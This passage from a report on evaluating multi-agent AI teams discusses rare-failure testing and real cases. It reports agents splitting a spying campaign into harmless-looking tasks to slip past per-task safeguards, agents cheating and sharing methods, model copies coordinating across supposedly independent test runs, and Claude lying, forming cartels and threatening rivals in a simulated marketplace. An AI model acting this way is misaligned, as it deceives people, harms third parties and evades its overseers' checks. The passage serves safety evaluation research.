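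Tests of teams also need many runs, because the same team can behave differently from the same starting point. A failure that occurs in 1% of runs has a 37% chance of never appearing in 100 runs. For this reason, Reid and colleagues prefer introducing faults deliberately to doing more ordinary runs when looking for rare failures. They also suggest multiplying the failure rate in simulation by a safety factor to estimate the rate in deployment, so a factor of five would turn a 2% rate into 10%. This is sensibly cautious, but they give no way to calculate the factor, and the estimate is still zero for any failure that never appeared in simulation.

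Testing whole teams is also expensive, and a team may change after the test as agents adapt to one another and developers add new ones. Reid and colleagues acknowledge in the 2026 report that current methods rely on simplified simulations that differ greatly from real use.

### Evidence from real use

A hacking group's spying campaign, which Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, is the clearest real case of harmless-looking tasks adding up to a harmful whole. The group divided the work into such tasks and gave them to separate Claude agents, according to Anderson's review for the Cooperative AI Foundation. Safeguards that checked each task separately did not detect the campaign's purpose.

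The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents is harder to interpret. Some agents cited their peers' behaviour as a reason to continue and used methods others had shared. But Anderson notes that an agent would probably not have found the message board unless it was already looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI had also switched off its monitoring for these tests and used models with weaker refusals. A single-agent test might therefore have revealed the tendency to cheat, but not how the group would develop or what it could achieve.

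Tests of single agents can accidentally become tests of teams. The UK AI Security Institute found that copies of Claude Mythos 5 used public code repositories to coordinate across test runs that were meant to be independent.

Deliberate multi-agent tests are still uncommon. According to Anderson, the reports that companies publish with new models contain only one, a simulated marketplace called Vending-Bench Arena, apart from some basic capability tests for Claude Opus 5. In that marketplace, Claude began lying, forming illegal cartels and threatening rivals after Anthropic trained it to resist hostile agents. The behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left the business-specific and adversarial training out of Opus 4.8.

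There is much less evidence from everyday use. The organisations that Reid and colleagues consulted by mid-2026 rarely designed agents to work together, except in programming. Public databases record failures only after they become known, and companies have little incentive to report the less noticeable ones they find themselves. Developers therefore have few real failure rates to check their simulations against.
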